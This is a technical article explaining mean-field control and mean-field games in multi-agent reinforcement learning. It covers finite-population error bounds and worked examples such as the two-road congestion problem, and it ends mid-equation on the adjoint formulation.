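# Mean-field control and mean-field games in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why their answers differ and when each approximation holds

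## Many agents and the distribution of their states

Mean-field control (MFC) and mean-field games (MFGs) are mathematical models of decision-making in very large populations of similar agents, such as drivers in a city or computers on a network. Both models replace the individual agents with one typical agent and a probability distribution, the mean field, which gives the share of the population in each state. Agents share a goal in MFC, while each pursues its own reward in MFGs. The two models can therefore lead to different behaviour even with the same rewards and dynamics. Both are approximations because they assume an infinite population, and real populations are finite.

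Much of the recent work on many-agent problems comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In the multi-agent version, many learners act in one environment, and what is best for one depends on what the rest are doing. This becomes very hard when there are many agents. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) points out that N agents with k actions each have k^N joint actions. With two actions and 100 agents, there are about 1.3 × 10^30.

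### The N-agent model

Take N agents, a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. At time t, agent i is in state s_t^i and takes action a_t^i. The empirical distribution M_t gives the share of agents in each state:

M_t(s) = (number of agents in state s at time t) / N

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s, and it may change over time. After acting, an agent in state s receives the reward r(s, a, M_t) and moves to a new state drawn from P(· | s, a, M_t). All agents have the same r and P, which depend on the other agents only through M_t. *Learning in Mean Field Games*, a survey by Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024), uses the standard example of a crowd on a grid throughout. The state is a position, the action is a step, and the reward falls as more agents stand on the same square. Some papers also let r and P depend on the shares of agents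 taking each action, which changes the notation more than the ideas.

The agents' names play no role in r or P, so M_t can replace the full list of states without losing relevant information. With 100 agents and 10 states, there are 10^100 joint states but only "109 choose 9", or about 4.3 × 10^12, empirical distributions, because these record only how many agents are in each state.

Four trillion is still too many to work with easily. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the individual randomness averages out, so a given policy and starting distribution produce a single flow of distributions μ_0, μ_1, μ_2 and so on. Finding a good policy still requires a search, but evaluating one candidate means following one sequence of ten-number vectors.

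### The team problem and the game

Nothing so far fixes what the agents are trying to achieve. Write J_i for the expected total reward of agent i when the agents use policies π_1, …, π_N:

J_i(π_1, …, π_N) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t^i, a_t^i, M_t) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. (Problems with a fixed last period often set it to 1.)

In the team problem, one planner picks all the policies to maximise the average (1/N) Σ_i J_i. In the game, agent i controls only π_i and cares only about J_i. The usual solution of the game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own J_i by changing only its own policy. Agents might observe everybody's state or only their own. Laurière and colleagues call policies that use only the agent's own state decentralised and describe them as much more tractable, but restricting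 the agents to these policies in general changes the Nash equilibria.

Each problem has its own measure of error. For the team problem, a policy's optimality gap is the average reward under the best team solution minus the average reward when all agents use that policy. For the game, exploitability is the most that a single agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If exploitability is at most some small number ε, the policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, called an ε-Nash equilibrium.

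A policy can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Laurière and colleagues describe a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which each agent chooses once whether to cooperate or defect. If c is the share of cooperators, a cooperator receives 3c − (1 − c) and a defector receives 4c. The average reward is therefore 3c, which is highest when everyone cooperates. But with 100 agents, one who defects while the rest cooperate receives 4 × 0.99 = 3.96, instead of the 3 it would receive by cooperating.

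| What all 100 agents do | Average reward | Optimality gap | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Defect | 0 | 3 | 0 |

So a claim that a mean-field policy is "nearly optimal" for a finite population means little until one knows which of the two errors is small. Exploitability is also easier to compute than the optimality gap. It requires only a best response to the given policy, which is a single-agent problem and can be solved without knowing any equilibrium. The optimality gap requires the value of the best team solution, which nobody can calculate directly for large N, so analyses of teams have to rely more on theoretical bounds.

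The learning literature mostly maximises rewards, whereas mathematicians working on control mostly minimise costs. A cost is a reward multiplied by −1. Carmona and Laurière attribute their own choice of costs to their "backgrounds and biases". The learning results below maximise rewards, and the control examples minimise costs. In the control examples, the average cost per agent is called the social cost.

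### Coin flips and propagation of chaos

If each of N agents flips a fair coin and goes left on heads, the share that goes left has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5/√N. The standard deviation is 0.05 for 100 agents and 0.005 for 10,000, so a population a hundred times larger has a typical error one tenth the size. By the law of large numbers, the share converges to 0.5 as N grows. Most error bounds for mean-field approximations contain the same 1/√N factor.

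The remaining randomness can worsen a team's performance. Suppose the team's loss is the squared distance between the share of agents that go left and one half. With N = 100 agents, a planner who sends exactly 50 each way gets zero loss. If each agent instead flips a fair coin, the average loss is 1/(4N) = 0.0025. In an infinite population, coin flips also split the agents exactly in half, so the mean-field model gives both arrangements zero loss.

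Agents in the model are not independent coins, though. Agent 1's state is part of M_t, and M_t affects where agent 2 goes next, so after one step the two are correlated. Propagation of chaos is the result that this correlation vanishes as N grows. Agent 1 makes up only 1/N of the distribution, and the distribution itself settles down to a predictable flow. Each agent ends up responding to that flow plus its own private luck, and private luck is independent across agents. ("Chaos" is an old physicists' word for statistical independence, and what propagates is the independence that the agents had at the start.)

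Carmona and Laurière state a version for discrete time, in which the N-agent system and the infinite system are subject to the same random shocks. If the dynamics are continuous in a suitable sense, then for any given policy and time, each agent's state in the N-agent system converges to its state in the infinite one, and the empirical distribution converges to the mean field. If the cost is also bounded and continuous, the expected social cost converges too.

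The policy in this theorem is fixed in advance. The theorem does not imply that the finite game's equilibria converge to mean-field equilibria, and it gives no convergence rate. Laurière and colleagues stress that convergence results for games are subtler than those for particles, because players react to each other's decisions.

### What the argument assumes

The agents must be interchangeable. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2024), in *Machine Learning Methods for Large Population Games with Applications in Operations Research*, require that all players have the same reward and transition functions and that those functions do not change when one permutes the players' states. A ride-hailing fleet with several kinds of vehicle fails the first requirement, and a model in which an agent follows one leader, or responds only to its neighbours on a network, fails the second.

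The others' influence must also depend only on the distribution, not on N. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) lists this scale invariance among the basic assumptions of the field. If a road has a fixed capacity of 50 cars, the delay depends on the number of cars on it. The same share of drivers then means free flow in a small town and a jam in a city. A mean-field model of that road makes sense only if capacity grows with the population.

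Finally, the random shocks must be independent across agents. A storm that hits every driver at once does not average out, however many drivers there are. Extensions relax each of these conditions but add complexity.

### How errors pass from one step to the next

The law of large numbers controls the error in a single step. Over many steps one also needs to know whether the dynamics shrink or magnify an error once it is there, and for this the basic tool is the population operator Γ. It takes today's distribution and the policy and returns tomorrow's distribution:

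Γ(μ, π)(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a μ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ)

Γ splits the share of agents in each state by the actions they choose, moves each part according to the transition probabilities, and adds up what arrives in s′. The mean field satisfies μ_{t+1} = Γ(μ_t, π) exactly, but the empirical distribution does so only up to sampling error.

For example, suppose a share m of the agents is infected. Each day, a healthy agent catches the infection with probability 0.5m, and an infected agent stays infected with probability 0.7. If m is 0.2 today, tomorrow's share is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22.

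A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. The distance between two distributions here is the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences in the fraction of agents in each state. Moving one agent out of 100 to another state changes two of these fractions by 0.01 each, for a distance of 0.02. If the reward has Lipschitz constant 3, that move can change any other agent's reward by at most 0.06.

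Rewards with a jump have no Lipschitz constant, and the mean-field approximation can fail for them at every N. Suppose a bridge closes when more than half of the agents are on it, and each agent decides whether to take it by flipping a fair coin. In the mean field, exactly half of the agents are on the bridge, so it stays open. In a finite population it closes nearly half the time, and adding agents does not remove this error. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) treats Lipschitz rewards and transitions as a minimal assumption, because without them an equilibrium is not even guaranteed to exist. Some popular test problems violate this assumption. In one of the crowd experiments by Laurière and colleagues, for example, the reward is −log μ(s), whose slope grows without bound as a square empties.

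For the population operator, Yardim and colleagues give the constant

L = K_μ + K_s/2 + K_a/2

K_μ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities with respect to the distribution. K_s is the largest distance between the next-state distributions of two agents that take the same action in different states, and K_a is the largest such distance for two agents that take different actions in the same state. In the infection example, K_μ is 0.5, K_s is 1.4, and K_a is zero because the agents have no choice of action, so L = 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2.

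Now compare the finite population with the mean field, starting both from the same distribution. Each step adds a fresh sampling error and passes on the old error, multiplied by at most L:

(error at t+1) ≤ c/√N + L × (error at t)

For finite states and actions, *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (2022) bounds the fresh part by a constant times (√|S| + √|A|)/√N, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. After t steps, the total error is at most (1 + L + … + L^(t−1)) times one step's error. This bound stays below twice the single-step error when L = 0.5, but when L = 1.2 it reaches about 26 times that error after ten steps and 187 times after twenty. In these bounds, L therefore matters at least as much as N.

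The provable error bound may be too pessimistic because it applies the worst slope at every step. In the infection example, the slope of the update is 1.2 − m, where m is the infected share, so it is close to 1.2 only when almost nobody is infected. The share settles at 0.4, where the slope is 0.8 and errors shrink.

When policies depend on the distribution, an error in M_t affects agents' actions and also their transitions. For such policies, *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* (2022) uses the constant 1 + 2L_P + L_Q(1 + L_P), where L_P is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions and L_Q is that of the policy. This constant is never below 1, so a bound that uses it cannot show that errors shrink over time. Over a long horizon, only discounting limits the sum of the error bounds.

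### Origins

The term "mean field" comes from statistical physics, where one particle responds to the combined effect of all the others. Economists reached a similar idea separately. Aumann in 1964 and Schmeidler in 1973 analysed populations with a continuum of players, and Jovanovic and Rosenthal studied sequential games of this kind in 1988. In 2006 and 2007, Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines in control engineering and, independently, the mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions gave mean-field games their name and present form. According to Laurière and colleagues, the advance over the older continuum models is that it is enough to represent a single player facing a distribution, rather than the whole continuum.

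The cooperative problem developed in parallel as the control of McKean-Vlasov dynamics, which are random processes whose evolution depends on their own probability distribution. Most of this early theory used continuous time and differential equations. Its numerical methods required full knowledge of the model and worked poorly for high-dimensional states, which left room for reinforcement learning. Gast and colleagues had already studied how a finite-agent decision problem converges to a mean-field one, and around 2018 to 2020 several groups began publishing learning algorithms for both models. Mondal and colleagues credit Gu and colleagues with the first proof, in 2020, that MFC approximates a finite team with an error of order 1/√N. They also found a mistake in an early version of the proof, which Gu and colleagues then corrected. Motte and Pham added shocks common to all agents. Carmona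 and Laurière's monograph, completed in June 2026 and based on lectures given in Chicago that spring, presents the cooperative side of this work as one discrete-time theory and discusses Nash equilibria mainly for comparison.

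## Mean-field control and mean-field games defined

Both models use the same reward function for a typical agent. Let μ = (μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, …) now stand for a whole flow of distributions, one for each time. If one agent uses policy π while the population follows this flow, the agent's expected total reward is

J(π, μ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t, μ_t) ]

Here s_0 is drawn from μ_0, a_t from π_t(· | s_t), and s_{t+1} from P(· | s_t, a_t, μ_t). The agent is one of infinitely many, so it cannot change the flow. The rest of the population may follow a policy other than π.

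If all agents do use π, they generate a particular flow, μ^π. It starts at a given μ_0, and the population operator gives the rest: μ^π_{t+1} = Γ(μ^π_t, π_t). The two problems are then:

- **MFC:** choose π to maximise J(π, μ^π).
- **MFG:** find a policy π̂ such that J(π̂, μ^π̂) ≥ J(π, μ^π̂) for every policy π.

Changing the policy changes both arguments of J in MFC but only the first in an MFG, where the flow stays fixed at the one π̂ generates. A mean-field equilibrium consists of a policy π̂ that satisfies the MFG condition and the flow it generates.

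| | Mean-field control | Mean-field game |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | One planner, for everybody | Each agent, for itself |
| Distribution when comparing policies | Recomputed for each policy | Held fixed |
| Type of problem | Maximisation | Fixed point |
| Finite problem it stands in for | Team | Game |

The planner can be a training procedure that computes one policy and copies it to every robot in a swarm. MFC also applies to problems without a population. Carmona and Laurière give the example of an investor who cares about the variance of a portfolio as well as its mean. The reward then depends on the probability distribution of the investor's own wealth, and that distribution changes with the investment policy.

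### The lifted decision process

One normally solves a single-agent decision problem by computing the value of each state and picking the best action there. This does not work for an individual agent's states in MFC. In a cybersecurity model that Carmona and Laurière use as a running example, each computer is either defended or undefended and either infected or susceptible, which makes four states. The planner's objective penalizes every defended computer and every infected one. The benefit of defending a susceptible computer depends on how many others are infected, which depends on what the planner does with computers in the other three states. The planner therefore has to choose the actions for all four states together.

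The solution is to treat the whole distribution as the state. This gives a new decision process, the lifted process, with a single decision-maker:

- The state is the distribution μ. In the cybersecurity model it consists of four shares that add up to 1.
- The action is a rule π(a | s) for the current period. In the cybersecurity model it consists of four probabilities, one for each state, that a computer in that state requests a change of protection.
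- The reward is the population average, R(μ, π) = Σ_s Σ_a μ(s) π(a | s) r(s, a, μ).
- The next state is Γ(μ, π).

The best achievable total reward from μ, written V(μ), satisfies the Bellman equation

V(μ) = max_π { R(μ, π) + γ V(Γ(μ, π)) }

This equation splits the value into the current average reward and the discounted value of the next distribution. It contains no expectation because the next distribution is certain. If shocks hit all agents at once, the equation needs an expectation over those shocks. Carmona and Laurière show that, under continuity and other technical conditions, applying the right-hand side to any two candidate value functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Repeated application therefore converges to the one correct V.

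Mean-field control (MFC) predates its use in reinforcement learning. *Discrete time McKean-Vlasov control problem* (2015) applied dynamic programming to a discrete-time model in which the distribution of actions also affects the dynamics. Two 2019 papers, *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning* and *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, then treated MFC as a reinforcement learning problem in which the population distribution replaces the individual state.

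The lifted process is a standard but large decision problem. Even with four individual states, the set of distributions is continuous. Rounding the shares to whole percentages still leaves 176,851 distributions, and this count rises steeply with the number of states.

Agents do not always need to observe the distribution to carry out the solution. If the planner knows μ_0 and there are no common shocks, it can compute the whole flow in advance and give each agent a rule for each time step that depends only on the agent's own state. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) uses policies that depend on the distribution for generality, but policies based only on an agent's own state were enough in its test tasks, which have stationary solutions.

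A single agent in a fixed environment can always do as well with some deterministic policy as with a randomised one. In MFC, a deterministic rule can do worse if agents get in each other's way, because it sends all agents in the same state to the same action. The planner can instead make a definite choice to send half of them left, which each agent carries out by flipping a coin.

### The fixed point in a mean-field game

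In an MFG, one starts by guessing a flow μ and holding it fixed. What remains is an ordinary single-agent problem with rewards and transitions that vary over time in a known way. For a finite number of periods, one solves it backwards from the last:

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a, μ_t) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, μ_t) max_a′ Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)

Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at time t and acting optimally afterwards. A policy that always picks an action with the highest Q_t is a best response to μ. Unlike the planner in MFC, the agent can choose its action in each state separately, because its choice in one state does not affect the flow it faces in the others.

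Next, we assume that every agent uses the best response and compute the resulting flow forwards with Γ. If this flow matches the guessed one, the policy and the flow form a mean-field equilibrium. If not, the guess was wrong, because agents who expected that flow would have produced a different one. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) defines an equilibrium in two equivalent ways, either as a policy and a flow that satisfy both optimality and consistency, or as a single policy that is a best response to the flow it generates.

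Several policies may be best responses to the same flow, and some of them may not reproduce it. Equilibrium requires only that at least one best response reproduces the flow.

In this procedure, each agent optimises against the flow it expects, and the flow is an equilibrium if the agents' resulting behaviour produces it. No one compares two flows and chooses the better one, so an equilibrium can be bad for all the agents. There can also be several equilibria with different rewards.

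The infinite population has its own version of exploitability, which Yardim and colleagues define as

max_π′ J(π′, μ^π) − J(π, μ^π)

Exploitability is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy. In a finite population, a deviating agent also shifts the empirical distribution slightly, so finite-population exploitability can differ from the mean-field version.

### Finite-horizon and stationary equilibria

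A finite-horizon equilibrium is defined for a given starting distribution μ_0 and number of periods T. It consists of a policy for each period, π_0, …, π_{T−1}, and the flow they generate. The policies usually differ between periods even if r and P do not change. Laurière and colleagues explain that the same action in the same state can earn a different reward in a later period because the population distribution will have changed.

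A stationary equilibrium consists of one distribution μ̂ and one policy π̂ that satisfy two conditions:

- **Stability:** μ̂ = Γ(μ̂, π̂), so the population as a whole stays put while individual agents move around.
- **Optimality:** π̂ maximises the discounted reward of an agent that starts from μ̂ and expects the population to remain at μ̂ forever.

Here μ̂ is part of the solution, whereas μ_0 in the finite-horizon problem is an input. The stationary version is easier to compute, but it describes only a population whose distribution has stopped changing.

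In the infection example from the previous section, a healthy agent's daily risk of infection doubles from 10% to 20% as the infected share rises from 20% to its long-run level of 40%. If agents could pay for protection, a policy computed for the long-run population would be based on twice the actual initial risk. The example has a second stationary distribution, in which nobody is infected. To avoid such ambiguity, Laurière and colleagues assume that each policy has only one stationary distribution.

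MFC also has a stationary version, but its objective differs from that of the lifted process started at a given μ_0. The planner maximises J(π, μ^π), where μ^π is now the stationary distribution under π, and the agents start from that distribution. The objective therefore ignores the transition to the new steady state, so a policy that takes years to bring infections down can score as well as one that takes a week. If the transition matters, the planner needs the version with a given μ_0.

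Laurière and colleagues define two further variants. In the ergodic one, agents maximise their long-run average reward. In the other, agents respond to a discounted average of the distributions over time, which depends somewhat on the starting distribution but still allows a policy that stays fixed over time.

### Optimising before or after the limit

Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle, in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games*, describe MFC and MFGs as closely related and "sometimes confused". They explain the difference with a square diagram that starts from the dynamics of N agents and applies two steps, optimisation and the limit N → ∞, in either order. Optimising first gives a Nash equilibrium for N agents, and taking the limit then gives a mean-field game. Taking the limit first gives McKean-Vlasov dynamics, and optimising then gives the control of those dynamics,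 which is MFC. The two orders generally give different answers, so the diagram does not commute.

Carmona and colleagues interpret the two routes as two kinds of deviation. Suppose all agents use a policy φ. To test whether φ is a Nash equilibrium, we change one agent's policy and keep φ for everyone else. With many agents, this barely changes the empirical distribution, so we can hold it fixed while optimising. To test whether φ is a cooperative optimum, we change every agent's policy at once. The distribution then moves by an amount that does not vanish as N grows, so we have to know how it responds before optimising. That response is simple only in the limit, so we take the limit first. Carmona and colleagues describe this as a difference in "the timing of the optimization".

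The arrow marked "optimization" means something different on each route through the diagram, since each agent optimises for itself on one and all agents optimise together on the other. It would therefore be misleading to read the disagreement as a technical problem with exchanging two limits. Laurière distinguishes the two problems at every N: the team problem's solution is a social optimum, and the game's is a Nash equilibrium. Under suitable conditions, social optima lead to MFC in the limit and Nash equilibria lead to MFGs, so each problem has its own diagram, which commutes.

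Carmona and colleagues could cite proofs that a mean-field equilibrium gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of the N-player game when N is large. But they called the converse question, whether the N-player game's equilibria converge to the mean-field one, widely open. Laurière now lists theorems in both directions, though the converse is still considered harder and requires separate conditions.

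### Two roads

Suppose each driver chooses between two roads. Road A always takes 1 unit of time. Road B takes x units, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Each driver makes only one decision, so a policy is the probability of taking B, and shorter travel times are better.

The MFG treats x as fixed when finding each driver's best response. If x is below 1, B has a lower cost than A, so every driver's best response is to take B. But then x would be 1, which contradicts the assumption. If x equals 1, both roads cost 1 and every policy is a best response, but only "always take B" reproduces x = 1. The unique mean-field equilibrium therefore has everyone on B at a cost of 1, the same as on A, so the drivers get no benefit from having B.

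For MFC, let x vary with the policy. A share 1 − x pays 1 and a share x pays x, so the average cost is

C(x) = (1 − x) + x² = 1 − x + x²

The derivative, −1 + 2x, is zero at x = 1/2, so the average cost is lowest, at 3/4, when half the drivers take each road. A planner who uses one policy for everybody can achieve this only by randomising, because "always A" and "always B" both give an average cost of 1.

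At this optimum, B costs 0.5 less than A, so if one driver alone raises its probability of taking B from 0.50 to 0.51, its expected cost falls by 0.005. If all drivers do the same, the average cost rises from 0.75 to 0.7501. The difference comes from each driver's effect on the others, called the externality term.

Now take N drivers who each choose B independently with probability 1/2. The share X on B has mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4N), so E[X²] = 1/4 + 1/(4N). The expected average cost is

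1 − 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/(4N) = 3/4 + 1/(4N)

No arrangement of N drivers has a cost below 3/4, and an exact split achieves 3/4 when N is even. The MFC policy's optimality gap is therefore 1/(4N), all of it due to the coin flips.

Suppose one driver always takes B instead. It contributes 1/N to the share on B, and the other N − 1 drivers contribute (N − 1)/(2N) on average, so its expected cost is 1/2 + 1/(2N). By flipping a coin like the rest, it would pay 3/4 + 1/(4N). Its gain is

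3/4 + 1/(4N) − 1/2 − 1/(2N) = 1/4 − 1/(4N)

The exploitability of the MFC policy is the amount a driver gains by switching to always taking B, which is its best response. This gain increases with N because a driver in a larger population adds less to the congestion on its own road.

If all N drivers take B, each pays 1. A driver who leaves for A also pays 1, so nobody gains by leaving.

| What all N drivers do | N | Average cost | Optimality gap | Exploitability |
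|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take B with probability 1/2 (MFC) | 10 | 0.775 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Take B with probability 1/2 (MFC) | 100 | 0.7525 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 |
| Always take B (MFG) | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always take B (MFG) | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each mean-field solution is accurate only for its own finite problem, however many drivers there are. The MFC policy is nearly optimal for a team even with ten drivers, but selfish drivers would abandon it. The MFG policy is an exact Nash equilibrium for every N, but a team that adopted it would have a cost a third higher than necessary.

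The finite game also has equilibria with exactly one driver on A. With ten drivers, that driver's cost is 1 and would still be 1 after switching to B. The other nine each have a cost of 0.9, so the average cost is 0.91. With 100 drivers it is 0.9901, so these equilibria approach the mean-field one as N grows.

### When all agents share one reward

In many cooperative problems, all agents receive the same reward, which depends only on what the population as a whole achieves. The reward function is then r(s, a, μ) = g(μ) for some function g, which does not include the agent's own state s or action a.

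With this reward, an agent in an MFG receives Σ_t γ^t g(μ_t) whatever it does, because the flow is fixed. Every policy is therefore a best response to any flow, including the one it generates, so every policy is a mean-field equilibrium, however poor the result. In MFC, the planner maximises Σ_t γ^t g(μ^π_t), which depends on π, so some policies are better than others. The MFC solution is one of the mean-field equilibria, but nothing in the MFG distinguishes it from the rest.

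In the earlier team example, the loss is the squared distance between the share of agents that go left and one half. If all agents go left, the loss is 0.25. This behavior is an equilibrium in the MFG because a single agent has no effect on the share. In MFC, half the agents go left and the loss is zero.

With 100 agents, a single agent has a small effect on the loss. If one goes right while 99 go left, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.49² = 0.2401, an improvement of 0.0099, or 1/N − 1/N² in general. So "all go left" is only an approximate Nash equilibrium of the finite game, though the approximation improves as N grows. The team's loss under "all go left" stays at 0.25 for every N. If 50 of the 100 agents switch, their small improvements add up to the full 0.25. The MFG leaves out this combined improvement because it sets each agent's effect to zero.

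The same problem arises in team theory, which studies decision-makers with a common goal but different information. Team theorists call a solution person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's result by changing only its own policy. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) recounts that, for a finite team that makes a single round of decisions, a convex cost and some regularity conditions can be enough to make such a solution the best overall. But a large team can be within ε of person-by-person optimality without being within ε of the best result. The 100 agents who all go left are within 0.0099 of person-by-person optimality but 0.25 away from the best result.

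Adding a small private penalty to the reward, such as one for the energy an agent uses to move, removes the ambiguity but can leave a bad equilibrium as the only one. Suppose all agents start on the right and each incurs a penalty of 0.01 for going left. In the MFG, an agent gains nothing by moving and incurs the penalty, so nobody moves and the loss remains 0.25. In MFC, the planner sends 49.5% of the agents left, and the total loss, including the movement penalty, is about 0.005.

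## Why the answers differ: each agent's effect on the others

The planner in MFC takes into account each agent's effect on the others, while an agent in the MFG ignores its own effect on them. This is the only difference between the two problems, as we can see by comparing their first-order conditions, the equations that hold when no small change of policy brings an improvement.

### A single choice

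Suppose each agent acts once, choosing from a finite set of actions. A policy is then a list of probabilities π(a), and in an infinite population π(a) is also the share of agents that choose a. Let the reward r(a, π) depend on these shares.

In the MFG, an agent takes the shares as given and uses only the actions with the highest reward. At an equilibrium, all actions in use therefore earn the same reward λ, and no other action earns more:

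r(a, π) = λ for every action a in use

The planner maximises the average reward, Σ_b π(b) r(b, π). The share π(a) appears in this sum both as a weight and inside the rewards, so the product rule gives two terms. At an optimum,

r(a, π) + Σ_b π(b) ∂r(b, π)/∂π(a) = λ for every action a in use

The value of λ usually differs between the two problems. The sum over b is the externality term, which adds up how everyone's reward changes when slightly more agents choose a.

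In the two-road example, which uses costs instead of rewards, B's travel time rises one for one with x, and the increase affects a share x of the drivers. The externality term is therefore x for B and 0 for A. The MFG condition is x = 1, and the MFC condition is x + x = 1, which gives x = 1/2.

*Social optimum of finite mean field games* (Niu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) obtains the same kind of sum for agents that move between finitely many states at a cost that depends on the others' choices. The paper holds later costs fixed when differentiating, so its term covers only the immediate effect.

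### Many effects of size 1/N

The MFG sets a single agent's effect on the distribution to zero, which is a good approximation for a selfish agent. With 100 drivers, 50 on each road, one driver moving from A to B raises the travel time on B from 0.50 to 0.51, so the driver changes their own travel time by 0.01. With 10,000 drivers, the effect is 0.0001.

The total effect on the others does not shrink in this way. With 100 drivers, each of the 50 already on B loses 0.01, for a total of 0.5. With 10,000 drivers, each of the 5,000 already on B loses 0.0001, and the total is again 0.5. In general, an agent changes each other agent's reward by an amount of order 1/N, and there are N − 1 others, so the sum stays about the same size as N grows.

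Huang, Sheu and Sun (2025), in *Mean field social optimization*, do this calculation in continuous time. They let one agent change its control for a short time ε and call the effect on the others' costs the "social impact". The change in each other agent's cost has a factor of 1/(N − 1), so the sum over all of them becomes an average over the population. The agent's move also disturbs the others' movements, but only by order ε²/N each. Summed over N agents, this disturbance is of order ε², which is negligible next to the main effect of order ε.

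This also gives a stricter form of person-by-person optimality. In the earlier team example, one agent that leaves the "all go left" arrangement barely changes the average loss, but with 100 agents it reduces the total loss by 0.99, and this reduction approaches 1 as N grows. In a large team, the bad arrangement therefore passes a test based on the average loss but fails one based on the total. Huang and colleagues use the total and show that, under regularity conditions, no single agent can reduce the total cost by more than an amount of order 1/N by deviating from the control law given by their mean-field equation. They describe this as a necessary condition for being close to the social optimum, so meeting it does not prove that the control law is close.

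### Derivatives with respect to a distribution

The derivative ∂/∂π(a) is taken by varying the share at a while holding the others fixed, so the shares no longer add up to 1. This is not a problem because only differences between such derivatives matter. Let U be any function of the distribution, and let D(a) be its derivative with respect to the share at a. Moving a small share ε of the agents from b to a changes U by about ε(D(a) − D(b)), which stays the same if the same constant is added to every D(a). For example, in a finite-state control problem in *Selection by vanishing common noise for potential finite state mean field games* (2020), the best rate of moving from state i to state j depends only on the difference between the value function's derivatives at i and j.

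If the state is a position x on a line, D(x) is called the flat derivative, and its slope in x is the Lions derivative. The flat derivative measures the effect of adding agents at x, and the Lions derivative measures the effect of nudging agents already there. Suppose U is the square of the population mean m. Then D(x) = 2mx, because adding agents at a larger x raises the mean more. The Lions derivative is 2m at every x, because a nudge of a given size changes the mean by the same amount wherever the agent is.

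### Several periods

With several periods, the externality term enters the Bellman equation. Let v̂_t(s) be the value of being in state s at time t for an agent in the MFG. In MFC, let v_t(s) be the derivative of the planner's value function V with respect to the share of agents in s, evaluated along the optimal flow. This derivative measures what slightly more agents in s would be worth to the whole population.

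Differentiating the planner's Bellman equation gives the second line below. The first is the agent's ordinary Bellman equation.

MFG: v̂_t(s) = max_a { r(s, a, μ_t) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, μ_t) v̂_{t+1}(s′) }

MFC: v_t(s) = max_a { r(s, a, μ_t) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, μ_t) v_{t+1}(s′) } + e_t(s)

The externality term e_t(s) is

e_t(s) = Σ_z Σ_a μ_t(z) π_t(a | z) { ∂r(z, a, μ_t)/∂μ(s) + γ Σ_s′ v_{t+1}(s′) ∂P(s′ | z, a, μ_t)/∂μ(s) }

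The sum runs over all agents, in their states z. Its first part is the effect on their current rewards, and the second is the effect on where they go next. The term is outside the maximum because the agents' actions at time t cannot change μ_t. It influences the choice one period earlier, when agents can still avoid or seek out state s. If rewards also depend on the shares of agents taking each action, as on the two roads, a similar term appears inside the maximum.

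In the earlier infection example, a healthy agent's daily risk is 0.5m. Suppose that m is 0.2 today, each day of infection carries a penalty of 1, and only today and tomorrow count, without discounting. An agent infected today incurs a penalty of 1 now, and its probability of being infected tomorrow rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so avoiding infection is worth 1.6 to an agent in the MFG. The planner also counts the infections that the agent causes. One more infected agent among N raises each healthy agent's risk by 0.5/N, and about 0.8N agents are healthy, so the agent causes 0.4 extra infections on average. Avoiding the infection is therefore worth 2.0 to the population.

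These equations require V to be differentiable. In continuous time, the corresponding equation generally has no smooth solution, according to *Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* (2020). V can have kinks, for instance at distributions where two quite different plans are equally good. The first-order comparison does not apply at those kinks.

The same separation appears in policy-gradient methods. Meunier, Pham and Reisinger (2026), in *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control*, split the gradient of the MFC objective into three parts. The first is the usual single-agent gradient, which a learner can estimate from sampled trajectories. The second comes from differentiating the rewards with respect to the distribution, and the third from differentiating the transitions and the policy in the same way. The first part alone is the gradient for an agent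 that takes the flow as fixed, and it is zero at a mean-field equilibrium. The other two parts are hard to learn because their formulas require knowing how rewards and transitions respond to the distribution.

### The adjoint equation and a charge for the externality

Much of the theory uses continuous time and minimizes a cost. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) compares the two problems for an agent whose state X moves at a speed α that the agent chooses, plus random noise. The agent's cost accumulates at rate α²/2 for effort plus f(X, μ) for its position, and g(X_T, μ_T) is added at the final time T. The best control is α = −Y, where the adjoint process Y measures how much the remaining cost would rise if X were slightly larger.

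In the MFG, Y ends at ∂_x g(X_T, μ_T), the slope of the agent's own final cost. In MFC it ends at

Y_T = ∂_x g(X_T, μ_T) + E[ ∂_μ g(X̃_T, μ_T)(X_T) ]

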